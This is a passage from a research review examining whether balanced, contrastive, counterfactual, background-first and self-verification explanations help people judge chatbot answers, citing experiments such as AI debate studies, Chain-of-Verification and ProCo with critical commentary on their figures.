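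People who said they knew the answer did much worse with reasons for and against than with the answer alone. Perhaps the objections led them to abandon correct judgments, but these figures may be based on very few responses. For example, 8 correct judgments out of 13 would give 61.5%. Palod and colleagues don't give the number of responses in each part of the table or test whether these differences could be due to chance.

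### When one side is plainly right

The main objection to for-and-against explanations is that they create a false balance. Giving both sides equal space suggests that the question is open, even when one side is plainly right. The fall from 87% to 73% in the experiment by Si and colleagues is consistent with this effect.

One problem that Palod and colleagues used shows how a prompt can create this impression. R1 had to evaluate an integral, and its answer was right. The reasons given against the answer were only that it would be wrong if someone had mistaken the type of function or had got −1 instead of 1 in a later step, with no claim that R1 had made either mistake. Someone who can do the integral will see that these objections are empty, but anyone else will see a technical paragraph of doubts about as long as the case in favour.

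Reingold and colleagues reply with an analogy to a court. An explanation that argues only for the AI's answer is already advocacy, so a judge who hears nothing else may give it too much weight. Courts let both sides speak in important cases as a matter of fair procedure. The analogy is a good argument against treating a one-sided explanation as neutral, but a weaker one for the prompts described here. Advocates in court can answer each other, but nothing directly answered ChatGPT's false statement about Joe Torre's ranking.

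In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy defended one of the statements over three rounds. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants instead questioned a single AI advocate for one of the statements, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

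An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single advocate.

These results answer part of the objection, since people moved towards the truth even though both sides had equal space. But in both experiments the single advocate was as likely to defend the false answer as the true one. A chatbot that is usually right would be much harder for debate to beat. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debate group started ten points behind the other group and finished only nine points ahead. The study's five experiments with people had 507 participants in total, and a nine-point difference between two groups of about 100 could easily be due to chance.

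Carro and colleagues also found signs that false positions are sometimes more persuasive than true ones. They had panels of judges discuss their answers after a debate. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

In their review of earlier research, debate helped judges when the debaters could draw on a text that the judges couldn't see. When they had no such text, debate did not consistently do better than letting judges answer on their own. Arguments seem to help more when they give readers new evidence, which a list of hypothetical errors does not do.

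The two sides also don't have to get equal space. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people made good use of cases where ChatGPT failed to argue for the wrong side. A prompt could preserve that clue by telling the model to say when it has no serious objection, rather than asking for reasons against every answer. But the model might find no objection to some of its wrong answers, which would make them more convincing. None of these experiments compared such a prompt with one that always asks for both sides.

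## Does it help to explain why this answer and not another?

The chatbot defends Los Angeles by saying that it is on the coast while Nevada is inland, which is already a contrastive explanation. It gives a reason to prefer Los Angeles to Reno, whereas a for-and-against explanation would also include the case for Reno.

### What do people want to know when they ask why?

Tim Miller concluded in a 2019 review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science that people who ask "Why P?" usually mean "Why P rather than Q?" The philosopher Peter Lipton called P, what happened, the "fact" and Q, the alternative someone had in mind, the "foil". A good answer includes only the difference between them. For example, if someone who wanted a sweet snack is asked why they ate raisins rather than peanuts, they can answer that raisins are sweet and peanuts are salty.

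Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, draw two advantages of contrastive explanation from this literature. The foil shows what the person expected, and so what they may have misunderstood. The explanation is also easier to give and to follow, because it can leave out everything the fact and the foil share.

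There is some direct evidence that people compare an answer with the alternative when explaining it, even without being prompted to. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) asked ten people to answer 100 common-sense questions and explain their answers in whatever way they liked. The participants explicitly compared the two options in 76% of one kind of question and 64% of another. But every question offered exactly two options, which encourages comparison.

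In conversation, people often leave the foil unsaid. A reporter supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the reporter was presumably asking why he robbed banks rather than living honestly.

In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people work out which alternative, or foil, a questioner has in mind. In one of their stories, only Frank wants cooler air, it is hotter outside than inside, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. The question could mean why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

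About 50 people chose the meaning they thought the questioner intended in each of 15 stories. Three other groups of about the same size saw the same alternatives and chose the one most likely to happen next, the one most similar to what happened, or the one that could have happened instead. The last group's choices matched the first group's best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what would happen next. People therefore seem to revise their idea of what else could have happened once they know the outcome. Before Sally acts, one might expect Frank to do something, but once she has opened the window, the question is why she didn't use the air conditioning.

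Language models were less reliable at this. GPT-5.2's most frequent choice matched people's in 10 of the 15 stories and Llama-3.1-70B's in 12, while two small models matched in 5 and 6, about as many as random choice would give. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may have to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why. Typing "Why Los Angeles rather than Reno?" takes little effort, but the reader must already have thought of Reno.

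### Predicting what the reader would have chosen

Buçinca and colleagues built a system that guesses the foil in advance. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. For her, the system works like this:

1. A formula scores how well each exercise suits Natalie's fitness, goals and preferences, using weights learned from the choices of an expert on exercise. The winner, pilates, becomes the AI's suggestion.
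2. The same formula, with weights learned from the choices of ordinary people working alone, predicts what most people would pick. The highest-scoring exercise other than pilates becomes the foil. Here it is resistance training.
3. The system compares the two exercises using the expert's weights:

$$\Delta = w\circ g(\text{Natalie},\text{pilates})-w\circ g(\text{Natalie},\text{resistance training})$$

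Here $g$ lists how well an exercise matches Natalie on each point, $w$ holds the expert's weights, and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Positive entries in $\Delta$ favour pilates, negative ones favour resistance training, and entries where the two exercises tie are zero.

4. GPT-4 turns the remaining points into prose. It concedes that resistance training may build more muscle but says that pilates does more for flexibility.

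The 628 participants first chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 people in one of five conditions, then for another five people without help. One group never had any help. Another saw the AI's suggestion with a one-sided explanation listing everything in its favour. Two groups saw the suggestion contrasted with what "many people" would choose (the foil), but for one of these groups the system picked the foil at random. The last group made their own choice first, and the system used it as the foil.

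| Help during the 14 choices | Score on the final test, without help | Agreement with the AI's wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |

The test scores are adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions. People who saw a contrast with a predicted foil learned significantly more than people who saw a one-sided explanation (p = 0.02), but the difference of eight percentage points is less than half a question on a five-question test. The evidence that the prediction itself mattered is weaker, because the advantage over a random foil was marginal (p = 0.09). A random exercise was often a sensible alternative, which may have narrowed the gap.

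The comparisons with people who had no help need more caution. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups that had AI help. They also tested learning immediately afterwards, so the improvement may not last.

Learning to choose exercises is different from noticing when the AI suggests the wrong one. The contrasts did not significantly change overreliance or accuracy during the 14 assisted choices. Accuracy was 56% with a predicted foil and 58% with a one-sided explanation, though people in either group could have scored 71% by accepting every suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people with AI help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone.

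The experiment gave contrasts little chance to reveal errors. To make the AI's mistakes plausible, the researchers had it suggest the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose and used the next most likely wrong exercise as the foil. Readers therefore never saw the right answer in these explanations, and the AI's suggestion was usually the better of the two wrong answers. Some people would also have chosen the same wrong exercise without help, so the 58% overstates how many mistakes the AI caused. Naming the foil might help readers catch errors if the foil were sometimes right, but this experiment didn't test that.

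A more general problem is that a contrast omits what the two options share. If pilates and resistance training were equally too strenuous for Natalie, the explanation would leave that out. This makes the explanation easier to read, but it can also hide a reason to reject both.

The group that chose first had the most relevant foil, their own answer. Earlier experiments had found that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing it, but this group agreed with wrong advice as often as the other groups did. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people are especially persuaded by an explanation of why their own choice is inferior. The group that chose first also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than people who saw the same kind of contrast before deciding.

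Across the groups with AI help, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. People who felt more connected to the AI, a feeling the questionnaire measured partly by asking about trust, tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.26) but also to overrely on it more (0.22).

### Does higher trust mean a better explanation?

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are software that chooses actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. These agents' explanations have an advantage over a chatbot's because they come from the same goals and rules that determined the action.

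Suppose such an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation gives six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine isn't in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, only two reasons remain: it had its own card, and it prefers to use that one. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated programs, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length once full explanations exceeded about ten reasons.

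Winikoff showed people three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. Some saw full explanations, some contrastive explanations and some no explanation. The analysis covers 104 people. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 with full explanations. Both differences were statistically significant.

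Median trust without any explanation was 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation differed significantly from that, so the results don't show that contrasts increased trust compared with no explanation. In two situations, people who saw full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust. If so, contrasts may have done better partly because they were short, and another kind of short explanation might have worked as well.

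If the systems were trustworthy, as Winikoff describes them, higher trust was probably a change in the right direction. But the results don't compare correct actions with mistakes, and participants never had to decide whether to accept what the system did, so we can't tell from the study whether their trust became more accurate or simply rose.

People didn't consistently prefer contrastive explanations either. They preferred them in two situations, preferred the full explanation in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. In one situation where they preferred the full explanation, a robot explained why it had flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by throwing it into the air. The contrastive explanation left out that the pancake had to be ready to flip, because that was true of both methods. Winikoff suspects that many participants had never considered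 throwing the pancake, and so weren't wondering why the robot hadn't.

### Can a language model say what would have changed its answer?

The exercise system and the BDI agents find their contrasts by comparing explicit weights or rules. A chatbot has no such list, and the differences it names may not have influenced its answer. One way to test its explanation is to ask for a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have to change for the model to answer differently. Strictly, a contrast compares two outcomes, whereas a counterfactual compares two inputs, but the distinction is less clear when there are only two possible answers.

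Suppose a model predicts that a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. A researcher asks what pressure would have made the risk low, and the model gives 110. The researcher can then give a fresh copy of the model the same patient with a pressure of 110 and see whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the explanation was false. If 130 would have been enough, the explanation was true but made blood pressure seem to matter less than it did.

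Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this test on seven models, using simple predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had only two to four facts per case, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every possible combination and find the smallest change that would have flipped it. They measured how far the model overshot:

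$$\text{excess distance}=d(\text{original},\text{model's version})-d(\text{original},\text{nearest case that flips})$$

A score of 1 would mean overshooting by the full width of the dataset. The score covers only versions that flipped the prediction.

When the models were asked only for a counterfactual, they nearly always gave one that worked, but the changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would have made a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such a large change would alter almost any prediction, so it doesn't show which feature mattered.

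When Mayne and colleagues told the models to make the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of counterfactuals that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 15% of the time, up from 3% without the instruction.

Unstable predictions don't explain most of these failures. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Measuring distance wasn't the main obstacle for the reasoning models either, since they picked the nearest of four cases at least 98% of the time.

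A more likely cause is that the models didn't try to predict their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter R1 model. Instead, the model often reasoned about the decision boundary of some other model that it had no access to. Instructing it to predict its own answers barely helped, raising the share of successful counterfactuals on house prices from 21.4% to 23.3%.

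### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and how well it did, but Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found a strong one in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on two tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, and deciding whether one statement follows from another. Each model edited the text to reverse its own judgment, then judged the edited version afresh. On the reviews, averaged over three prompts, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

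The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues tested no model known to be smaller than 27 billion parameters, while much of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues measured happened below that size. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than the 32-billion-parameter one in only three of six comparisons.

The film reviews were also an easier test. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" will probably lead any competent model to classify a review as positive, whether or not the model can identify what determined its first judgment. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how similar the edited text was to the original, but they couldn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked. A large model may therefore be good at editing text to reverse its answer without being able to identify the smallest edit that would work.

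Some prompts can make these explanations look better without making them more faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to first list the words that had led to their judgment and then change only those words. Averaged across the 20 combinations of model and task, the share of edits that fell on words people had marked as relevant rose from 40% to 46%. The edited text also tended to stay closer to the original.

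Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt made the explanations less faithful, but their figures are more mixed. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised the share of edits that reversed the model's judgment in 11 of the 20 combinations, and the average rose from 62% to 63%. For the three Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters, though, it lowered that share on both tasks. The largest drop was for the 72-billion-parameter model on film reviews, from 94% to 83%, even though more of that model's edits fell on the words people had marked. Those edits may have seemed more plausible to a reader despite being less faithful, but nobody showed them to readers.

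### Can a comparison improve the model's own answer?

A contrast written before the answer can help the model choose. Paranjape and colleagues tested this before chatbots were in common use. They took sentence patterns people often use to compare things, such as "P is … while Q is …", and had one language model fill in the gaps without knowing which option was right. A second model, GPT-2 XL, read the completed sentences and chose an answer. For the question about a sweet snack, a useful sentence would be that peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet.

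Contrastive explanations raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy without further training, from 54.8% to 60.3% on a set of pronoun puzzles and from 62.6% to 73.4% on questions about everyday physical tasks. An earlier method, in which a model asked and answered its own clarifying questions, reached 55.1% and 69.5%. After training on the tasks, the gains from contrastive explanations shrank to 1.7 and 3.8 points.

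Swapping the two options in the sentences, so that peanuts became sweet and raisins salty, lowered accuracy by as much as 8%, so the model was using the content of the comparison to some extent. But that content was often false, so an explanation that helped the model could still misinform a reader. Paranjape and colleagues asked online workers to assess contrasts from cases where the method had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The workers judged only 43% of them factually correct for the pronoun puzzles and 39% for the physical tasks. In one successful explanation, a GPS was the right way up while the map was upside down, which fitted the puzzle but was made up.

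Later work applied contrasts to documents that a model retrieves before answering. Besch and Gerstenberg describe Contrastive-RAG, a group of methods that train models to distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones and improve their answers to factual questions. A reader could check the passages being compared, whereas the earlier method relied on what the model had learned in training.

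## Does it help if the model first recalls background or checks its claims?

Explanations can contain made-up contrasts, as in the experiments by Paranjape and colleagues, which is one reason to get their content right before anyone reads them. Two kinds of prompt are meant to do this. Background elicitation has the model state the definitions, facts and principles a question depends on before answering it. A verification prompt has the model draft an answer, split it into separate claims and check each one. Unlike a general request for criticism, this produces specific questions that can each be answered separately.

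### Recalling background first

Researchers have no settled name for background elicitation. Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) tested an early version, "self-talk", on GPT-2 and similar models in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*. One puzzle was to work out which of two graduates, Brett or Ian, found a job less quickly, given that one of them had done an internship. The program supplied the start of a question, such as "What is the purpose of", and the model finished it ("the internship?") and wrote several answers, including that internships help people find jobs. The program added each answer to the puzzle in turn and chose the graduate whose name made the most probable text.

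Self-talk improved results on four of six sets of common-sense questions, made almost no difference on one and lowered them on another. Online workers judged the statements that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and rated only 40% of them helpful and about 60% factually correct. Paranjape and colleagues used contrastive sentences partly to replace self-talk's generic questions with ones about the specific answer options.

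Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, dropped the fixed questions. They showed GPT-3 five examples of a question paired with useful background and had it write up to 20 statements for each new question. The examples avoided giving the answer away. For the number of wings on a penguin, the background was that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a bird. A second model, usually T5, then read the question with each statement separately and chose an answer by this rule:

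$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_{a}\;\max_{0\le m\le M}\;p(a\mid k_m, q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $k_m$ is one of the $M$ statements, and $k_0$ means no statement. The method therefore picks the option that gets the highest probability with any one statement or with none. If a true statement gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a false one gives a wrong answer 0.95, the method picks the wrong answer.

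Step-back prompting, from *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023), is closer to what a chatbot user could type. The model first answers a more general question. For example, if asked what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas when its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold, the model starts with the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$. The law implies that the pressure falls to a quarter. The table gives some results for all three methods.

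| Method and model | Test | Accuracy without background | Accuracy with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-talk, GPT-2 | Everyday physical tasks | 63.4% | 69.5% |
| Self-talk, GPT-2 | General common sense | 34.0% | 26.9% |
| Generated knowledge, T5 | Numerical facts about everyday things | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Generated knowledge, T5 trained on the task | School science | 76.7% | 80.3% |
| Step-back, PaLM 2 | School physics | 66.4% | 73.2% |
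| Step-back, PaLM 2 | School chemistry | 70.9% | 81.8% |
| Step-back, GPT-4 | School physics | 69.4% | 84.5% |
| Step-back, GPT-4 | School chemistry | 80.9% | 85.6% |

Most of GPT-4's large gains came from reasoning before answering rather than from the background. With just "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, GPT-4 scored 82.9% on physics and 85.3% on chemistry. Stepping back added another 1.6 points in physics and 0.3 in chemistry. Background prompts may add less to reasoning models, which already work step by step, though none of these experiments included one.

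Stepping back also introduced mistakes. On the physics questions, it corrected 20.5% and made 11.9% newly wrong. These percentages are probably shares of all the questions, since that would fit the size of the overall gain. Wrong or incomplete principles caused fewer than a tenth of the remaining errors. In most of them, PaLM 2 stated the right principle but then reasoned or calculated badly.

### Can a reader use the background?

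General facts are easier to check than a conclusion. Someone who can't solve the gas problem can find the ideal gas law in a textbook, and someone who doesn't know which city is further west can look up two longitudes. Background also gives readers facts they may not know, which ordinary explanations tend to leave unstated.

The background may be false, however. Two specialists rated a sample of the statements that had changed whether T5's answer was right. They judged 83% mostly correct and 13% harmful, meaning they supported a wrong answer or contradicted the right one. One statement that led T5 to a right answer was that a tripod is a kind of easel, when in fact an easel is a kind of tripod. A reader who trusted the statement because the answer was right would have been misled.

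True background can also mislead if the model selects it to suit an answer. Asking for the background first reduces this risk, because the model hasn't yet written an answer to justify, but doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues use a rule that selects statements that favour one option. A reader who checks such statements one by one won't find the problem, because it lies in what the model left out.

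*What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023) is the only controlled experiment on readers reported here. A question-answering system answered complex questions from a passage that didn't contain everything needed, and the experiment varied how much of the missing background people saw. With the background, people were better at identifying wrong answers, and overreliance fell significantly. But they also became more confident in their own judgments, whether those judgments were right or wrong.

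That is encouraging evidence about background that a question requires. It doesn't show what happens when a chatbot supplies false or one-sided background. The rise in confidence suggests that people misled by such background may be quite sure of themselves. No study reported here has tested this on readers.

### Checking a draft without looking at it

*Chain-of-Verification* is the best-known verification prompt. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed it to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements of fact. It has four steps:

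1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. The model reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. The model answers each question without seeing the draft. It places Clinton's birth in Chicago, Trump's in Queens and Bloomberg's in Boston.
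4. The model compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version, which keeps Trump and drops the other two.

The procedure relies on models being more accurate on short, direct questions than in long answers. About 17% of the names in Llama 65B's lists were right, but when the researchers asked about each name separately, the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

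Hiding the draft matters because a model that can see Clinton listed as a New Yorker is more likely to repeat the claim when checking it. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared versions that hid different amounts of the draft. The first two columns of results give the share of listed items that were correct, and the last gives the share of facts in short biographies that an automatic fact-checker could support.

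| Version | What the model sees when it answers the checks | People by birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | – | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | The draft and all the questions | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | All the questions, but not the draft | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | One question at a time, without the draft | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, plus a separate comparison | One question at a time, without the draft | – | – | 71.4% |

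Every version that hid the draft did better than the joint version. Answering each verification question separately made no consistent difference, and each list test had only about 55 questions, so the ranking of the two-step and factored versions is uncertain. On the biographies, hiding the draft added 2.9 points, and an extra prompt that compared each check with the draft added another 7.7. This suggests that a model can find the right fact and still fail to notice that its draft contradicts it.

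Some of the improvement came from the model saying less. On the birthplace lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. The tradeoff was better for the biographies. By my calculation from the published averages, the best version cut unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography and supported facts by only about 0.5.

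Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions, with a precision of 22% compared with 19% on the Wikipedia categories. In examples from ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question proposed. A question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the draft's claim, which partly defeats the purpose of hiding that claim from the model.

Later descriptions sometimes omit this detail. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) lists the four stages without mentioning that the model should answer the questions independently of the draft. Anyone who built the procedure from that summary could easily end up with the joint version, which performed worst.

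### Working backwards from the answer

Another way to check an answer is to work backward from it to the question. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this method ProCo in *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*. For example, suppose Keith has 20 books, Jason has 21, and the question is how many they have together.

1. The model answers, say, 42.
2. The program replaces an important detail of the question, the "key condition", with an unknown. Keith now has $X$ books, Jason has 21, and together they have 42.
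3. The model solves for $X$ and gets 21.
4. Since Keith really has 20, the program rejects 42 and asks the original question again, adding that the answer is probably not 42. It allows up to three rounds.

For factual questions, the hidden detail is a name or a concept. Several names may fit, so the model also judges whether its new answer and the original detail could both be correct.

With GPT-3.5, ProCo raised accuracy on school maths problems from 78.6% to 87.1%, while a general instruction to find mistakes lowered it to 75.1%. ProCo changed right answers to wrong ones 2.5% of the time and wrong answers to right ones 8.2% of the time. These rates imply a gain of 5.7 points, not the 8.5 in the accuracy scores, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. On four sets of factual questions and one of common-sense questions, ProCo beat Chain-of-Verification by 2 to 4.6 points. ProCo's inventors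 ran both methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Background and checking can also work together. When GPT-3.5 wrote its own background documents before answering questions that required several facts, it scored 38%, against 28% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Adding ProCo raised this to 47%. On common-sense questions, the documents alone did worse than step-by-step reasoning (67.3% against 72.9%). Combining them with ProCo raised the score to 76.4%, about a point better than ProCo alone.

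### One question, both procedures

The question about Los Angeles and Reno shows what each procedure can and can't catch. A prompt for background might read:

> First state the general facts needed to decide which of two cities is further west. Then use them to decide whether Los Angeles or Reno is further west.

A good reply would say that longitude measures east–west position, that in North America a higher figure means further west, and that Los Angeles lies near 118 degrees and Reno near 120, so the answer is Reno. A poor reply would say that California is on the Pacific coast and that Nevada lies to its east. Those statements are just as easy to look up, but they suggest the wrong answer, Los Angeles.

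Chain-of-Verification starts from the chatbot's original defence of Los Angeles. The obvious checks are whether Los Angeles is on the coast and whether Nevada is inland. Both claims are true, so the model keeps its wrong answer and now has two confirmed facts that seem to support it. The procedure works only if the model also checks whether the conclusion follows from those facts, for example by asking for each city's longitude.

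ProCo doesn't help much here. If Los Angeles is further west than $X$, then $X$ could be Las Vegas, Denver or Boston. To judge whether $X$ could also be Reno, the model must answer the original question again. Working backwards is more useful when the answer determines the hidden detail, as it does in an arithmetic problem.

The table covers four ways the model might have gone wrong. Its entries come from reasoning about the procedures, not from tests.

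| Cause of the error | Background first | Checks with the draft hidden | Checks using a map service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows both longitudes but went by the coast | Caught if the background includes longitude | Caught if a check asks for the longitudes | Caught if a check asks for the longitudes |
| The model usually puts Reno at 120 degrees but wrote 112 this time | Missed if the slip is in the background | Probably caught | Caught |
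| The model took the lower figure to be further west | Caught if it states the rule correctly | Caught if a check asks for the rule | Caught if the service compares the positions |
| The model always puts Reno at 115 degrees, where Las Vegas is | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The last row is the hardest case, because a model that repeats a false belief every time will state it as fact in the background and confirm it in the checks. Hiding the draft doesn't help, since the model isn't copying the error from it. Working backwards can fail in the same way. If a model misread the problem about the books as asking for the difference, it would answer 1, then find that Keith must have 20 books for the difference to be 1, and accept its answer.

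These studies don't give a reliable rate for mistakes that a model repeats every time it is asked. Llama got about 30% of the separate questions about names wrong, but that figure doesn't show how many of those mistakes it would repeat. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 solve each problem three times and take a vote. This was less accurate than ProCo, and they attribute the result to the model making the same mistake repeatedly. In experiments by Phan and colleagues, reasoning models rarely recovered from their own errors, as opposed to planted ones, which also suggests that models repeat their mistakes.

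Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the model would correct 4 of them if asked afresh but repeat the other 6 errors. If it used the checks perfectly, its accuracy would rise from 90% to 94%, but the reader would see the remaining 6 errors alongside checks that seem to confirm them. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that showing users the checks would make the model's decisions easier to interpret, but they didn't test this on anyone.

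### Checking against an outside source

Correcting a repeated error requires information from outside the model. Dhuliawala and colleagues used no tools, but they proposed letting the model use a search engine to answer its checking questions. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) takes up that idea by combining self-checks with retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. It warns that Chain-of-Verification without outside data may confirm wrong answers, especially in fields such as engineering, where the details are specialised and change often.

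The biography test suggests that search matters most for very rare facts. PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, did better than Chain-of-Verification on those facts and worse on more common ones. Overall, 61.6% of its facts had support, compared with 71.4% for the best version of Chain-of-Verification. But its biographies were much longer, with roughly 25 supported facts in each, compared with about 9. Which is better depends on whether the reader minds false statements more than missing ones.

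Recalling background can also improve search, by giving the model a broader query. One question Zheng and colleagues used was which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. A search for those months may find nothing, but a search for her education history will probably find the answer. On questions of this kind, PaLM 2 scored 41.5% without search, 57.4% when it searched with the original question and 68.7% when it searched with the broader one. Of the remaining errors, 45% came from failing to find the right information. Most of the rest were mistakes in reasoning from passages that did contain it.

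A model can answer wrongly even when its prompt contains the sentence it needs. Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) found in *SelfElicit* that models' internal attention, which determines how much each word influences the next, favoured the relevant sentences even when the answer was wrong. Their method marks those sentences in a supplied text and has the model read it again, so "elicit" here doesn't mean recalling background. This raised a small Llama model's score from 58.9% to 68.5% on questions requiring several facts. Prompting the model to copy out the relevant sentences first reached 66.3% and needs no access to the model's internals, but across all the tests it took about seven times as long as answering directly.

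Outside sources also have to address the question being asked. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 where the saying "patience is a virtue" comes from, expecting the answer to be the *Psychomachia*, a fifth-century Latin poem. With search, the model cited a web page that traced the saying to *Piers Plowman*, written around 1360. According to that page, the poem contains the first known record of the saying in English. That may well be true, but the question was about the saying's origin. With ProCo's backward check added to the search, the model cited a different page and gave the expected answer.

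## Do people check AI answers when checking is made easy?

A model that holds a false belief can confirm it when checking its own answer, which leaves the reader to find the mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them check whether the answer is correct. The paper's standard for improvement is "complementary performance", which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone.

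Their example of an easy check is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path can take a long search, but a reader can follow the drawn one in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. An AI that predicts a stranger will commit another crime can list the facts that most influenced the prediction, such as the person's age. But readers can't use that list to check the prediction, because the outcome also depends on things that neither they nor the AI can know.

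Being able to check each statement in an explanation is not enough, since the true statements about Los Angeles and Nevada supported a false conclusion. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem in which an AI is asked which of a maze's three exits is nearest. The AI names one and draws the path to it, but the reader can't tell whether another exit is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation wouldn't help, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would.

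On this view, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. A post-hoc explanation is more useful than a faithful one if the reader can check only the post-hoc one.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of study and task by whether the explanation enabled verification. In all five where it did, people and the AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were public, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they classified the arguments Bansal and colleagues showed with law school admission questions as not enabling verification, although a careful reader could have checked them against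 the question.

Even perfect checking has limits, because a reader who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and the reader working alone is right with probability $h$, then a reader who always recognises a right answer will have

$$\text{accuracy}=p+(1-p)\cdot h$$

In an example from Fok and Weld, the AI is right 10% of the time, and two people working alone are right 80% and 50% of the time. If they checked the AI's answers perfectly, their accuracy would rise only to 82% and 55%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, they would reach 96% and 90%. These figures assume that the questions the AI gets wrong are no harder for the two people than the rest.

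### What makes checking worth the effort?

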